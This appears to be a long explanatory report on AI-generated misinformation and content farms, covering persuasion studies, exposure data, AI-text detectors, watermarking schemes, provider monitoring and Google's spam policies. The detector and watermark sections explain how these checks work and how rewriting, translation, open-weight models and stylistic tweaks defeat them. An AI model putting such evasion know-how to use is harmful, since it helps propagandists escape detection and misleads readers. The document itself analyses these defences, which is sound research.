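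Conversations can change opinions a good deal. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 1,406 people had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued against their existing view. Some discussed universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and others discussed an unrelated topic. The conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared conversations with recent models to ordinary campaign advertisements and concluded that AI can be a powerful alternative.

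But the first study takes its title from a different test, in which an AI assistant subtly argued for a position for eight weeks while people used it for ordinary purposes. The effect was roughly 0.05 points on the same scale, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation. One likely reason is that people rarely had conversations in which the assistant could be persuasive. The experiment with GPT-3's articles has the same weakness as the open conversation, because in both the researchers made sure that people received the message.

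People's trust in a chatbot also affects how much it persuades them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a model was 28 per cent less persuasive when a short message warned participants that it was biased against their party.

Simon and Altay suggest that chatbots persuade mainly by giving accurate facts and good counterarguments, which would make them less useful for spreading falsehoods. In one experiment they cite, a chatbot greatly reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in a real conspiracy, the CIA's MK Ultra programme. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) is evidence against their view. The objection that researchers usually pay people to take part in these conversations still applies.

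### The sceptical case

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) make the main argument against the alarm in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They accept that AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but argue that making more of it, improving its quality or targeting it more closely would make little difference.

On quantity, they argue that producing more false stories leads people to read more of them only if people want more than they can find. But such stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, and they rarely sit behind a paywall, as good journalism often does. Most go unnoticed. People who read a lot of misinformation have no special access to it. They tend to be strong partisans or to have little trust in institutions, and they reject reliable news that is just as easy to find. Conspiracy theories, for example, are available online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries.

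People can also read only so much in a day, so a new false story has to displace something else before it can influence anyone. Since AI doesn't increase attention or demand, Simon, Altay and Mercier expect the extra stories to have little effect.

They also doubt that better quality would make misinformation much more effective. Photoshop has long allowed people to make convincing fakes, yet many propagandists still use crude ones or real pictures out of context. A polished article may even work less well if readers prefer something that looks authentic. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they would seldom see the improved fakes.

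AI can also make reliable news more appealing. Because people see much more reliable news than misinformation, Simon, Altay and Mercier calculate that AI would have to improve the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before the gain to misinformation outweighed the gain to reliable news. The range makes sense if 1 to 5 per cent of what people see is false, which would mean 19 to 99 reliable items for every false one. But this calculation combines all news into a single total in which true items offset false ones, even though accurate reports about football do not protect a reader who believes a false story about a vaccine.

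A model can adapt a message to a particular kind of reader, but somebody still has to deliver it, and delivery was already the expensive part. Experiments with political advertising have found that tailoring messages to people's personalities has small effects, which depend heavily on context. Simon, Altay and Mercier also note that language models lacked direct information about individual users. They mention chatbots that befriend people before misleading them, but set the idea aside as speculative. The eight-week experiment has since tested something similar and found little effect, though its assistant did not pose as a friend.

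This evidence comes mainly from rich democracies with many competing news outlets. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that AI might do more damage elsewhere.

### A small group sees most of it

Records of people's web visits support the claim that most people see little misinformation. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed this research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. Untrustworthy sites accounted for 5.9 per cent of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. From 2017 to 2021, they made up 0.1 to 4.4 per cent of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Americans, however, estimate that 65 per cent of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

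A campaign can reach many people and still make up very little of what they see. Posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts, reached as many as 126 million people on Facebook before the 2016 election, but they made up 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

Even these averages exaggerate what a typical person sees, because a small group accounts for most of the exposure.

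| Group | What it accounted for |
|---|---|
| 1% of Twitter users | 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites around the 2016 election |
| 1% of Twitter users | 70% of exposures to Russian influence accounts |
| 6.3% of YouTube users | 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels in late 2020 |
| the fifth of Americans with the most conservative information diets | 62% of visits to untrustworthy sites during the 2016 campaign |

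In the first row, 1 per cent of users account for 80 per cent of the exposures, so the average user in that group saw about 400 times as many of these links as the average user outside it. Budak and colleagues want platforms to focus on these heavy users, who face the greatest risk of harm.

The data have gaps, particularly for mobile apps. Most of the studies also relied on lists of untrustworthy sites, so they counted accurate articles on those sites as untrustworthy and missed false articles elsewhere. Relying on lists is a bigger problem for AI content farms, because new ones appear faster than anyone can list them. The figures also end in 2021, so they don't show how many people now come across these farms through Google Discover.

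Other researchers take the threat more seriously. Scientific American reports that academics are vigorously debating its extent, and describes a commentary in *Nature* that calls online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think.

### The sceptics' premises against newer evidence

Fact-checkers are seeing more AI fakes than before. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). Its *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI-generated content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked. But fact-checkers choose what to check, and AI may partly have replaced older ways of faking. The figures are compatible with the sceptical argument if people see no more false claims in total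 than before.

In *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 fakes that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026, including videos, audio, images and false statements by chatbots. They judged 94 substantially misleading, but only 46 of the 112 had real potential to contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health.

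The study assessed only what might happen and did not measure whether viewers' beliefs changed. People in Britain saw the 112 fakes tens of millions of times over 15 months, an average of fewer than two views per person in a country of nearly 70 million. The sample leaves out many fakes, so total exposure was higher, but the study cannot show by how much.

Cooke (2026) quotes Demos, a British think tank, as saying that millions of people report encountering AI-generated political content, often repeatedly. These poll results are hard to interpret because people are poor at recognising AI-generated material and tend to overestimate how much misinformation they see.

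The claim about demand fits political websites better than it fits feeds. People who visit a conspiracy site have usually gone looking for it, but Google Discover recommended a story about disappearing banknotes to French readers who had not. Full Fact investigated invented Facebook stories about British politicians performing acts of kindness, and found that some readers left admiring comments as if the stories were true. Comments can't show how many others were fooled, but these stories reached people without appealing to anger or a taste for conspiracies.

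Experiments support the sceptics more clearly on quality. GPT-3's propaganda was about as persuasive as propagandists' existing articles, and DCWeekly's articles did not become significantly more or less convincing when a model rewrote them. A propagandist who replaces human writers with a model therefore saves money or publishes more, but is little better at persuading each reader. This conclusion would have to change if newer models prove much more persuasive in fixed texts.

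In their 2025 paper, Simon and Altay concede that AI may help producers of misinformation more than newsrooms, which have a reputation to lose, and that machine-written articles could matter more on subjects that few reliable sources cover. But they maintain that AI had no outsized effect on the 2024 elections and that persuading voters is hard by any method. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections at zero. A false article is therefore unlikely to change many people's votes, though people can believe a false story without voting differently.

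The two researchers also expect trusted news outlets to protect readers. They argue that AI can do little to make a source seem more trustworthy, and that established newsrooms have mostly used it openly and responsibly. Later evidence weakens both points. Iranian operators used ChatGPT to get invented authors into real publications, and Brown Brothers Media bought sites that readers already knew. Russell and colleagues found that American newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI.

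### Harm without false belief

Readers may also respond to fakes by doubting news in general. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people short videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Afterwards, participants classified more online news as false but were no better at telling true from false.

General suspicion of this kind mostly hurts accurate reporting, because accurate items outnumber false ones. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 news items, of which 40 are false, and starts rejecting an extra 5 per cent of everything. The reader rejects two more false items and 48 more true ones.

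This makes the loss of trust one of the better-supported harms, although the experiment tested videos about AI, not machine-written articles. Simon, Altay and Mercier warn that alarming reports about fake news may have a similar effect. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at recognising false news but already too sceptical of true news.

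It is less clear whether AI has lowered trust in society as a whole. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports a poll for Full Fact in which 48 per cent of people said that political misinformation had affected their trust in institutions such as the government and parliament. But the question was not limited to AI, and people do not always know why they lost trust.

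Politicians can exploit this doubt by dismissing real evidence as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the tactic in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) with more than 15,000 American adults, who read about real scandals and hypothetical denials by the politicians involved. Calling a story misinformation increased support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but mostly failed when there was a video. The experiments show that the tactic can work, but not that AI has made it more common or more effective. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that Trump questioned the authenticity of the damaging *Access Hollywood* tape years before today's AI tools existed. They argue that the tactic's success depends mainly on partisanship and on how much people already trust the politician.

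Content farms can also harm newsrooms by taking their readers and advertising money. The damage from lost visits can be written as

lost income = visits to farms × share that would otherwise have gone to newsrooms × newsroom income per visit

Brown Brothers Media claimed 50 million page views a month. If a tenth of those would otherwise have gone to real newsrooms that earn 2 cents a view, the newsrooms lost $100,000 a month. If half would have, they lost $500,000 a month. Both shares are guesses, and there seems to be no good measurement of the true share.

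Investigators have documented parts of the process by which content farms could take income from newsrooms, including articles that farms copied from newspapers and reputable organisations' advertisements beside invented stories. But some visitors to a farm would otherwise have read nothing, and an advertiser that leaves a farm may spend the money on Facebook instead of a newspaper. Newsrooms have also lost visits to AI summaries in search results, so their falling income is not a measure of how much they lost to the farms.

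## Detectors, watermarks and controls on model access

According to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a propagandist who uses a language model depends on four stages: someone builds a capable model, the propagandist gets access to it, the text reaches people, and some of them believe it. Others can intervene at each stage.

| Stage | Possible countermeasures |
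|---|---|
| building the model | make its output detectable, make it more truthful, restrict training data or AI chips |
| access to the model | screen and monitor users, release models more cautiously, guard against theft |
| spread of the content | have platforms and AI companies identify machine text together, require proof that a poster is a person |
| formation of belief | teach people to judge media, offer them AI tools that help them check claims |

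A content farm needs only the first three, since its income does not depend on belief.

Goldstein and colleagues found no measure that would be enough by itself, and several that apply when models are built look weak. A model that made only true statements could still write slanted articles, and its accuracy might make them more persuasive. Export controls on chips, which the United States imposed on China in October 2022, can slow work on future models but don't affect existing ones. Governments run some of the most effective propaganda operations, and they are best placed to get around such controls.

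AI-text detectors try to recognise machine-written text by looking for traces that models leave by accident. A developer can also add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that software can later recognise.

### How detectors work

Pangram, a commercial detector, is a classifier trained on many texts labelled as human or machine-written. Its developers adjust its parameters until it labels most of them correctly. The training examples for the free version, Open Pangram, include human texts paired with versions that a model wrote or edited, which steers the classifier towards differences in style rather than subject.

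Binoculars needs no labelled examples because it measures how predictable a text is to language models. A model assigns a probability to each token in the text, and the lower the probability, the greater the "surprise". Language models mostly generate likely tokens, so their text tends to get lower surprise scores from other models than human text does.

Surprise alone would be misleading, since any article on an odd subject is hard to predict. Binoculars therefore uses two similar models and divides one measure by another:

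score = average surprise at the text / average surprise of one model at the other's predictions

The score divides a text's average surprise by a baseline for how surprising machine text would be in the same context. If the baseline is 2.5, a text with an average surprise of 2.0 scores 0.80 and one with 2.4 scores 0.96. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) used a cut-off of 0.85, which would flag only the first text. The paper also ranked Pangram first of seven detectors for accuracy, ahead of Binoculars and the other free ones.

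The two methods make different mistakes. Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram and Binoculars on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022 and found that both flagged 5,278 of them, about as many as chance would produce. Flagging a text only when both detectors do would therefore cut false positives to 0.3 per cent. But it would catch fewer than 60 per cent of the machine-written texts in a large English collection, because each detector missed more than a quarter of them.

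A newer method is to ask a leading chatbot who wrote the text. In a test by Desai and colleagues, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing, while Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94 per cent of the time.

### New models, edited text and translations

The best detectors now make few mistakes with text that a model wrote from scratch. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught about 97 per cent of the fully machine-written ones. Among 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram.

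Rewritten text is harder to detect. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce old scientific abstracts to their main points and then rewrite them from those points. Content farms do much the same with newspaper stories. Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5 per cent of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8 per cent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) quotes an evaluation in which Pangram 3.3 missed just 0.14 per cent of machine text. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 in September 2026, and its successor may do better.

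Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to test how well they handled new models. A detector trained on one model's rewrites caught nearly all rewrites by that model. A detector trained only on the same company's earlier models usually still caught more than 85 per cent, but it caught only 27 per cent for GPT-5 and 4 per cent for Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. A single release can therefore make a good detector nearly useless until its developers retrain it. Running a separate detector for each of the 23 model versions caught almost every rewrite, but together the detectors wrongly flagged 12 per cent of human abstracts.

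Light editing causes another problem because people disagree about what should count as machine-written. In one collection that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest edits changed only 2 per cent of the words. Pangram and GPTZero have a "mixed" label for such cases. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT and found that they rarely labelled these essays machine-written, but made many more false accusations when "mixed" counted as AI use. Trying to catch edited text therefore means accepting more false accusations.

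Detectors are also weaker in languages other than English. Even the commercial Pangram 4 caught 71 per cent of the non-English machine texts used by Visokay and colleagues, and Binoculars caught 15 per cent. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram 4.1's documentation says the detector is not meant for AI translations. This is a serious gap because French content farms translate articles from foreign outlets and the Pravda network publishes in dozens of languages.

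Short texts give any detector little evidence, so social media posts are harder to judge than articles. Some operators also try to disguise their text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes propagandists who told ChatGPT not to use em dashes. Somebody had removed the dashes from a finished article on a Ghanaian news site, leaving a garbled sentence. Avoiding dashes may fool a reader who looks for them, but probably not a detector that weighs many features.

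### False accusations at scale

A false-positive rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but it means that a detector wrongly flags 10,000 of every million human pages.

| Detector and type of human text | Wrongly flagged | Per million human pages |
|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram, English web pages from before 2022 | 4.5% | 45,000 |
| any detector with a 1% false-positive rate | 1% | 10,000 |
| Pangram 3.3.2, scientific abstracts | 0.02% | 200 |
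| Pangram 4, web pages from before 2022 | 0.01% | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, English texts in test collections | 0.01% | 100 |

The last three rates are imprecise because each comes from only one or two errors. For Pangram 3.3.2, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 5 to 1,100 wrong flags per million. Small tests are even less informative. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but a detector that is wrong 1 per cent of the time would do the same about one time in eight.

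Checking also costs money. At Pangram's standard price of 5 cents per 100 words, a 1,000-word article costs 50 cents to check, six times what it cost to write with GPT-4 in 2023. Desai and colleagues put the price of checking 1,000 documents of 751 words on average at $376 with Pangram and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A large platform could presumably negotiate a discount or build its own detector, but a small newsroom or a volunteer fact-checker would pay more to check a farm's articles than the farm paid to produce them.

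A wrong flag can damage a named author's career, whereas a site with one page wrongly flagged among millions may lose only a few visitors. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and a detector's score alone cannot settle such a dispute. NewsGuard has analysts check what the detector finds, which is safer but limits how many sites the company can cover.

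### How a watermark works

A watermark can make false accusations much rarer, because the developer knows exactly which pattern to look for. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known method. It adds a few steps each time the model chooses a token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, as usual.
2. The software turns the previous token into a number and uses it as the seed, or starting point, for a random number generator.
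3. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The same seed always produces the same lists.
4. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token.

A bonus of 2 raises the odds of a green token against a red one about sevenfold. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88 per cent of the time. The bonus has little effect when only one choice is sensible. After "Barack", for instance, "Obama" may have a probability of 99 per cent. Even if it is red and every alternative is green, it keeps a probability of 93 per cent, so the text still makes sense.

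To check a text, software recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It needs the rule for making the lists but not the language model, so checking is cheap. A person who knows nothing of the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ (gamma) the green share of the vocabulary. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens has 130 green ones. The expected number by chance is 100, and the standard deviation, the lower half of the formula, is √50, or about 7.1, so z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat anything above 4 as watermarked. About 30 in a million human texts would exceed that threshold by chance and be wrongly flagged. The software must count repeated phrases only once, or a repetitive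 human text could also be wrongly flagged.

The researchers tested the method on about 500 news-like passages of 200 tokens each, written by a small model. On average 159.5 tokens were green, giving a z-score of about 8.4, and the test recognised 98.4 per cent of the passages. Most of the passages it missed were highly predictable, for example because the model was reproducing a text from its training data, so the watermark had few choices to influence.

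### SynthID-Text

Google uses a related method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, described the method in the journal *Nature* in October 2024 and published the code for other developers to use.

SynthID-Text chooses each token in a knockout tournament. The software draws a set of candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. In each round, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a random-looking score for every candidate. The candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher score advances, with ties broken at random. The overall winner becomes the next token in the text. A detector with the key can recalculate the scores, which are higher on average in watermarked text than in text written by a person.

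Google can set up the tournament so that, averaged over many possible keys, each token keeps its original probability, which should protect the quality of the writing. In a live test with nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally.

In May 2025 Google announced a website where people could check material for its watermarks, initially open only to selected testers. Google also runs Discover, so it could easily check the articles it recommends there for its watermark. This would catch only farms that use Gemini and publish its text largely unchanged.

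### Rewriting, translation and open-weight models

A watermark can survive a fair amount of editing. Suppose that 80 per cent of a text's tokens are green, as in the test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and that an editor leaves a share s of the neighbouring pairs of tokens intact. Half of the remaining tokens will be green by chance. With half the vocabulary green, this gives

z = 0.6 × s × √T

| Text | Tokens | z if unedited | Share of pairs that must survive for z = 4 |
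|---|---|---|---|
| social media post | 40 | 3.8 | cannot reach 4 |
| passage of 150 words | 200 | 8.5 | 47% |
| article of 1,000 words | 1,330 | 21.9 | 18% |

The watermark in a long article can survive a thorough edit, but a typical post is too short for a detector to find its watermark, even unedited. Some versions use several earlier tokens as the seed. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that this makes the mark more fragile, because changing one word also changes the lists for the words after it.

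Translating an article breaks all the word pairs that a watermark detector checks, and having another model rewrite it breaks most of them. OpenAI developed its own text watermark but had not released it by August 2024, when the company acknowledged that both methods could defeat it. Many content farms already translate or rewrite articles as part of their business, although the last model they use could add its own watermark.

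The bigger weakness is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Both watermarks are extra steps in the software that picks the tokens, so a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out, even where the law requires AI companies to mark their output. Musser notes that researchers are trying to build watermarks into the parameters themselves, so that they survive further training, but in 2023 it was still unclear whether this could work.

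Even if every large company watermarked its models' text, a checker who found no watermark could not tell whether the text came from a person, an open-weight model or a company whose key the checker does not have.

### Monitoring and bans

Companies that run models on their own computers can control access as well as mark the output. They can ask customers what they want the model for, limit how much each may generate, refuse certain requests, and monitor accounts and close those that break the rules. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2. It at first required anyone who wanted GPT-3 to describe their intended use, but dropped its waiting list after about eighteen months. Goldstein and colleagues describe such limits as a collective action problem, because they work only if all providers adopt them, but each can gain customers by being less strict.

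Musser estimated how much monitoring costs a propagandist. When a company closes an account, somebody has to open a new one, which Musser assumes takes between half an hour and two hours. At the wages in his model, that work costs $6.84 on average. A draft from a human-machine team costs about 7 cents, so the effect of monitoring on the propagandist's costs depends on how often the company catches the user.

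| Chance of detection per draft | Added cost per draft |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 cents |
| 1 in 100 | 6.8 cents |
| 1 in 10 | 68 cents |

Musser estimates that for a model that gets three drafts in four right, the company would have to detect about 4 per cent of drafts, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.9 to 12 per cent, before paying people to write the posts became cheaper than using the model. Monitoring hardly matters if the company detects 1 draft in 1,000, but if it detects 1 in 10, human writers are cheaper.

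All this assumes that the propagandist has no other model to use. Suppose an open-weight model is 90 per cent as good. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a usable post costs 9.4 cents with the monitored model, 10.5 cents with the open one and 36 cents with human writers. Monitoring can then add at most about a cent a post before the propagandist switches models, or roughly $100,000 over ten million posts. Without the open model, it could add as much as 27 cents a post, or $2.7 million, before the propagandist switched to human writers. Averaging over the full ranges, Musser estimates that even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of that size.

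Since 2023 this limit has probably fallen further. GPT-3's articles were already about as persuasive as those of real propagandists, and current open-weight models are far more capable than GPT-3. Desai and colleagues found that open-weight models including Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 were clearly behind the best closed models at judging who had written a text, but writing propaganda is a much easier task. If an open model produces as many usable drafts as a closed one, monitoring cannot impose any lasting cost per post. The operator only has to pay to set up the open model. In one of Musser's examples, an operator spends $600 adapting an open model and recovers the money after about 130,000 posts.

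Musser's calculation covers only money, and propagandists do not always choose the cheapest method. Some prefer easy-to-use tools, and Russian operations were slow to adopt deepfakes despite years of warnings. Many operators still used ChatGPT in 2026, although they must have known that OpenAI monitored it. Controls on access can therefore stop or delay careless users and amateurs, even if they cannot stop a well-organised group.

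### What bans reveal

The best argument for monitoring model use is that it can expose an operation as well as hinder it. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report, which indicated that the operation had gone ahead without the model's help.

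The refusal did not stop the campaign, but a hashtag in the report helped OpenAI find it. Investigators traced the hashtag to posts on X, Blogspot and other sites. The user's other documents described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics, such as forging documents and filing false complaints to get accounts closed. OpenAI matched some of these claims to public posts but could not confirm all of them. By the user's own count, one unit made more than 50,000 posts, and fewer than 150 of them received over 300 shares or comments.

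Monitoring can also connect accounts that seem unrelated. OpenAI matched comments that one user had generated in batches to posts by several X and Telegram accounts. The pro-Russian network Rybar was behind these accounts, but none of them declared a link to it. In another case, a tip from Meta led OpenAI to a user, probably in Russia, whose articles appeared on African news sites under the name of an invented scholar, "Dr Manuel Godsin". Meta removed the Facebook pages that carried the user's posts.

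Musser's figure of $6.84 per detection leaves out the loss of a propagandist's network of pages and followers. A propagandist can open a new ChatGPT account in an hour or two, but may need months to replace that network. But OpenAI's reports do not show how often exposure does lasting damage to an operation.

Newer detectors may help platforms work out which company to ask about a suspicious text. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98 per cent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers, many of which publish open-weight models, the leading models were right at most 35 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 often mistook text by Kimi K3 for Claude's. Correctly naming the developer of an open-weight model would be of little use anyway, because the developer has no record of what people do with their own copies.

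Stricter monitoring could therefore reduce what investigators learn if it leads more operators to run models themselves. The Chinese user claimed that teams in one province had already tried this with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm the claim. OpenAI learned of it only because the user had asked ChatGPT to edit the report.

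## Search rules, advertising and labelling laws

AI companies cannot control a content farm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, but the farm still needs visitors and advertisers. Google can send it fewer visitors, advertisers can avoid buying space on it, and governments can require it to label its articles.

### What Google's spam policies forbid

Sites must follow Google's spam policies to appear in its search results. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced three new spam policies on 5 March. The examples in the table come from the full text of the policies.

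| Policy | What it forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|
| scaled content abuse | producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with little or no value to users | translating or rewording other sites' articles in bulk |
| expired domain abuse | buying a lapsed domain and using its past reputation to rank worthless pages | casino pages at a former school's address |
| site reputation abuse | putting a third party's pages on an established site mainly so that they rank higher | payday loan reviews on an educational site |

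None of these policies depends on whether a machine wrote the text. An older rule singled out automatically generated content, but Google says it isn't always clear whether a poor page was made purely by automation. It therefore worded the rule on scaled content to cover work by people, machines or both.

A ban on machine text would have covered a newspaper's automated earthquake reports and a hair salon's home page, but allowed everything that Demand Media's freelancers wrote. Google would also have had to rely on error-prone detectors. The present rules have a drawback too, because Google has to infer a site owner's purpose from signs such as copied text or thousands of similar pages.

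Google seems to tolerate machine text as such. Position Zéro's *Google pénalise-t-il le contenu IA ?* (2026) describes a study in which Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing software, examined 331,000 pages and found no sign that Google automatically excludes AI content.

Google's policies already forbid most of what the known farms do. French operators translate other outlets' articles in bulk and AutoBait used lapsed domains, both of which break the rules. Google's examples of abuse also include creating several sites to hide the scale of an operation. Brown Brothers Media is a less obvious case. Only the rule on scaled content clearly applies to it, because it bought publications that were still running, so their domains had not expired, and an owner is not a third party on its own site.

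### Spam updates in 2026

Google enforces the policies with software and with manual actions, which are penalties imposed after a person has reviewed a site. It also releases occasional spam updates, which change the software to catch spam that still ranks well. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, counts four such updates in 2026 by early October and reports that the interval between them had shrunk to 37 days. According to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*, Google staff told a conference in Barcelona that they needed more updates because there was so much more new content, and that they were using AI to find spam.

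GSQi's *Google’s August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) describes four anonymous sites that lost rankings after the update of 18 August, which took just over two days to complete. One site, in a field where bad information can cause serious harm, combined pages generated from templates with machine-written passages. It disappeared from the results for more than 200,000 search terms. Another site, which consisted of product lists copied from Amazon with machine-written text underneath, disappeared from the results for more than 14,000 terms. Recovery usually takes months, even after the owner has removed the spam.

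These cases show that the penalties can be severe, but not how often Google catches content farms, because GSQi, a consultancy that advises sites on recovering from such losses, looked for sites that had been hit. As described, none of the four was a fake news site.

Google's figures are hard to interpret. Google says it filters out 40 billion spam pages a day, a number Schwartz notes is not new, and that its search results are 99 per cent free of spam. If that means one result in a hundred is spam, and spam is spread randomly, about one in ten pages of ten results would contain some (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 per cent). The percentage also doesn't cover Discover, where many farms get their visitors.

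### A year of promises about Discover

Shortly before the 2024 policies, 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* reported that Google News was promoting machine-written copies of other outlets' work. Google replied that it did not focus on whether a person or an AI had written an article. Under the new rules, Google can hold that position and still remove the copies. But Brown Brothers Media's articles were at the top of Google News in 2026 and disappeared only after journalists exposed the company.

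Discover had the same problem on a larger scale. Waugh (2025), in *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings*, reported that in November 2025 a false story about free television licences for British people over 60 appeared near the top of the feed, where 2.95 million people could see it. The story came from a site called "mountainbrooksolarproject". Google repeated to Press Gazette that it kept most such spam out of Discover, but said it was working on a fix.

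Search Engine Land's *Google Discover fixing fake AI spam problem* mentions a theory that the spammers were buying expired domains that Google had once trusted. The site's odd name fits that theory. If the theory is right, Google Search's existing defences against this practice worked less well in Discover.

A farm can profit even if Google removes a story quickly. If 1.39 per cent of those 2.95 million people had clicked, which was the average rate in Upworthy's tests, the site would have had about 41,000 visits. At 2 cents a visit, the site would have earned $820 from an article that cost a few cents.

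In February 2026 Google updated Discover to show less clickbait and more original articles from sites with expertise in their subject. French audience figures suggest that the update did not solve the problem of machine-written news. GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) measured visits to 232 mostly machine-written news sites, which Next had found among Discover's top 1,000 sites or on Microsoft's portal MSN. The sites had 23 million visitors in April 2026, nearly 40 per cent of the French population, up from 15.7 million in October 2025. More than 60 per cent of the traffic came from Google and 17 per cent from Meta. Many of the visitors were over 65.

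These figures are some of the best evidence that farms reach ordinary readers, but they count anyone who opened a single article in the month as a visitor. The average visitor also viewed only a third as many pages as on traditional news sites, and the figures do not show how many articles were false. GESTE represents online publishers, which compete with the farms for readers. The increase may be partly due to a longer list of sites in the second measurement.

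Google took stronger action on the night of 3 November 2026, when it removed nine large French sites from Discover. This account comes from Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), an openly machine-written summary of an article by the French news site Next. The nine sites had supplied about 2 per cent of the articles that Discover showed in France. Google's message to one publisher cited scaled content abuse and cloaking, which means showing search engines a different page from the one visitors see.

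Few of the nine were anonymous farms. Three were magazine sites owned by the publisher Reworld Media, and four were sections of the Ouest-France and 20 Minutes newspaper sites, run by a subcontractor. Readers had good reason to trust these names. Google could easily have found out who was behind them, but it still took a year from the promised fix to act.

In December, *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026) reported on slides in which Google says Discover uses signals developed for Search to recognise low-quality AI content. It is too early to measure the effect.

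### When a ranking rule becomes a competition case

The European Union's Digital Markets Act limits Google's power over publishers by restricting how the largest platforms treat the businesses that depend on them. The European Commission questioned whether Google's site reputation policy complied with the act, and Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced a compromise. Since 30 August, a manual action under the policy has affected only the results shown to people outside the European Economic Area. Inside the area, Google may instead rank the affected section of a site separately from the rest, so that the section gradually loses the benefit of the site's reputation.

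Google complains that an overly broad reading of the law could stop it from protecting users. Publishers can reply that a company with so much control over their traffic should not decide alone which of their commercial partnerships are legitimate. The compromise does not change the rule on scaled content, which Google cited in November.

### Exclusion lists, inclusion lists and filters

Advertisers can cut a content farm's income without reducing its visits. With an exclusion list, an advertiser's software bids on any site except those on the list. This keeps the advertiser's reach wide. NewsGuard adds hundreds of sites a month to its list, but a new farm still earns money until somebody lists it, and its owner can then move to another domain for a few dollars.

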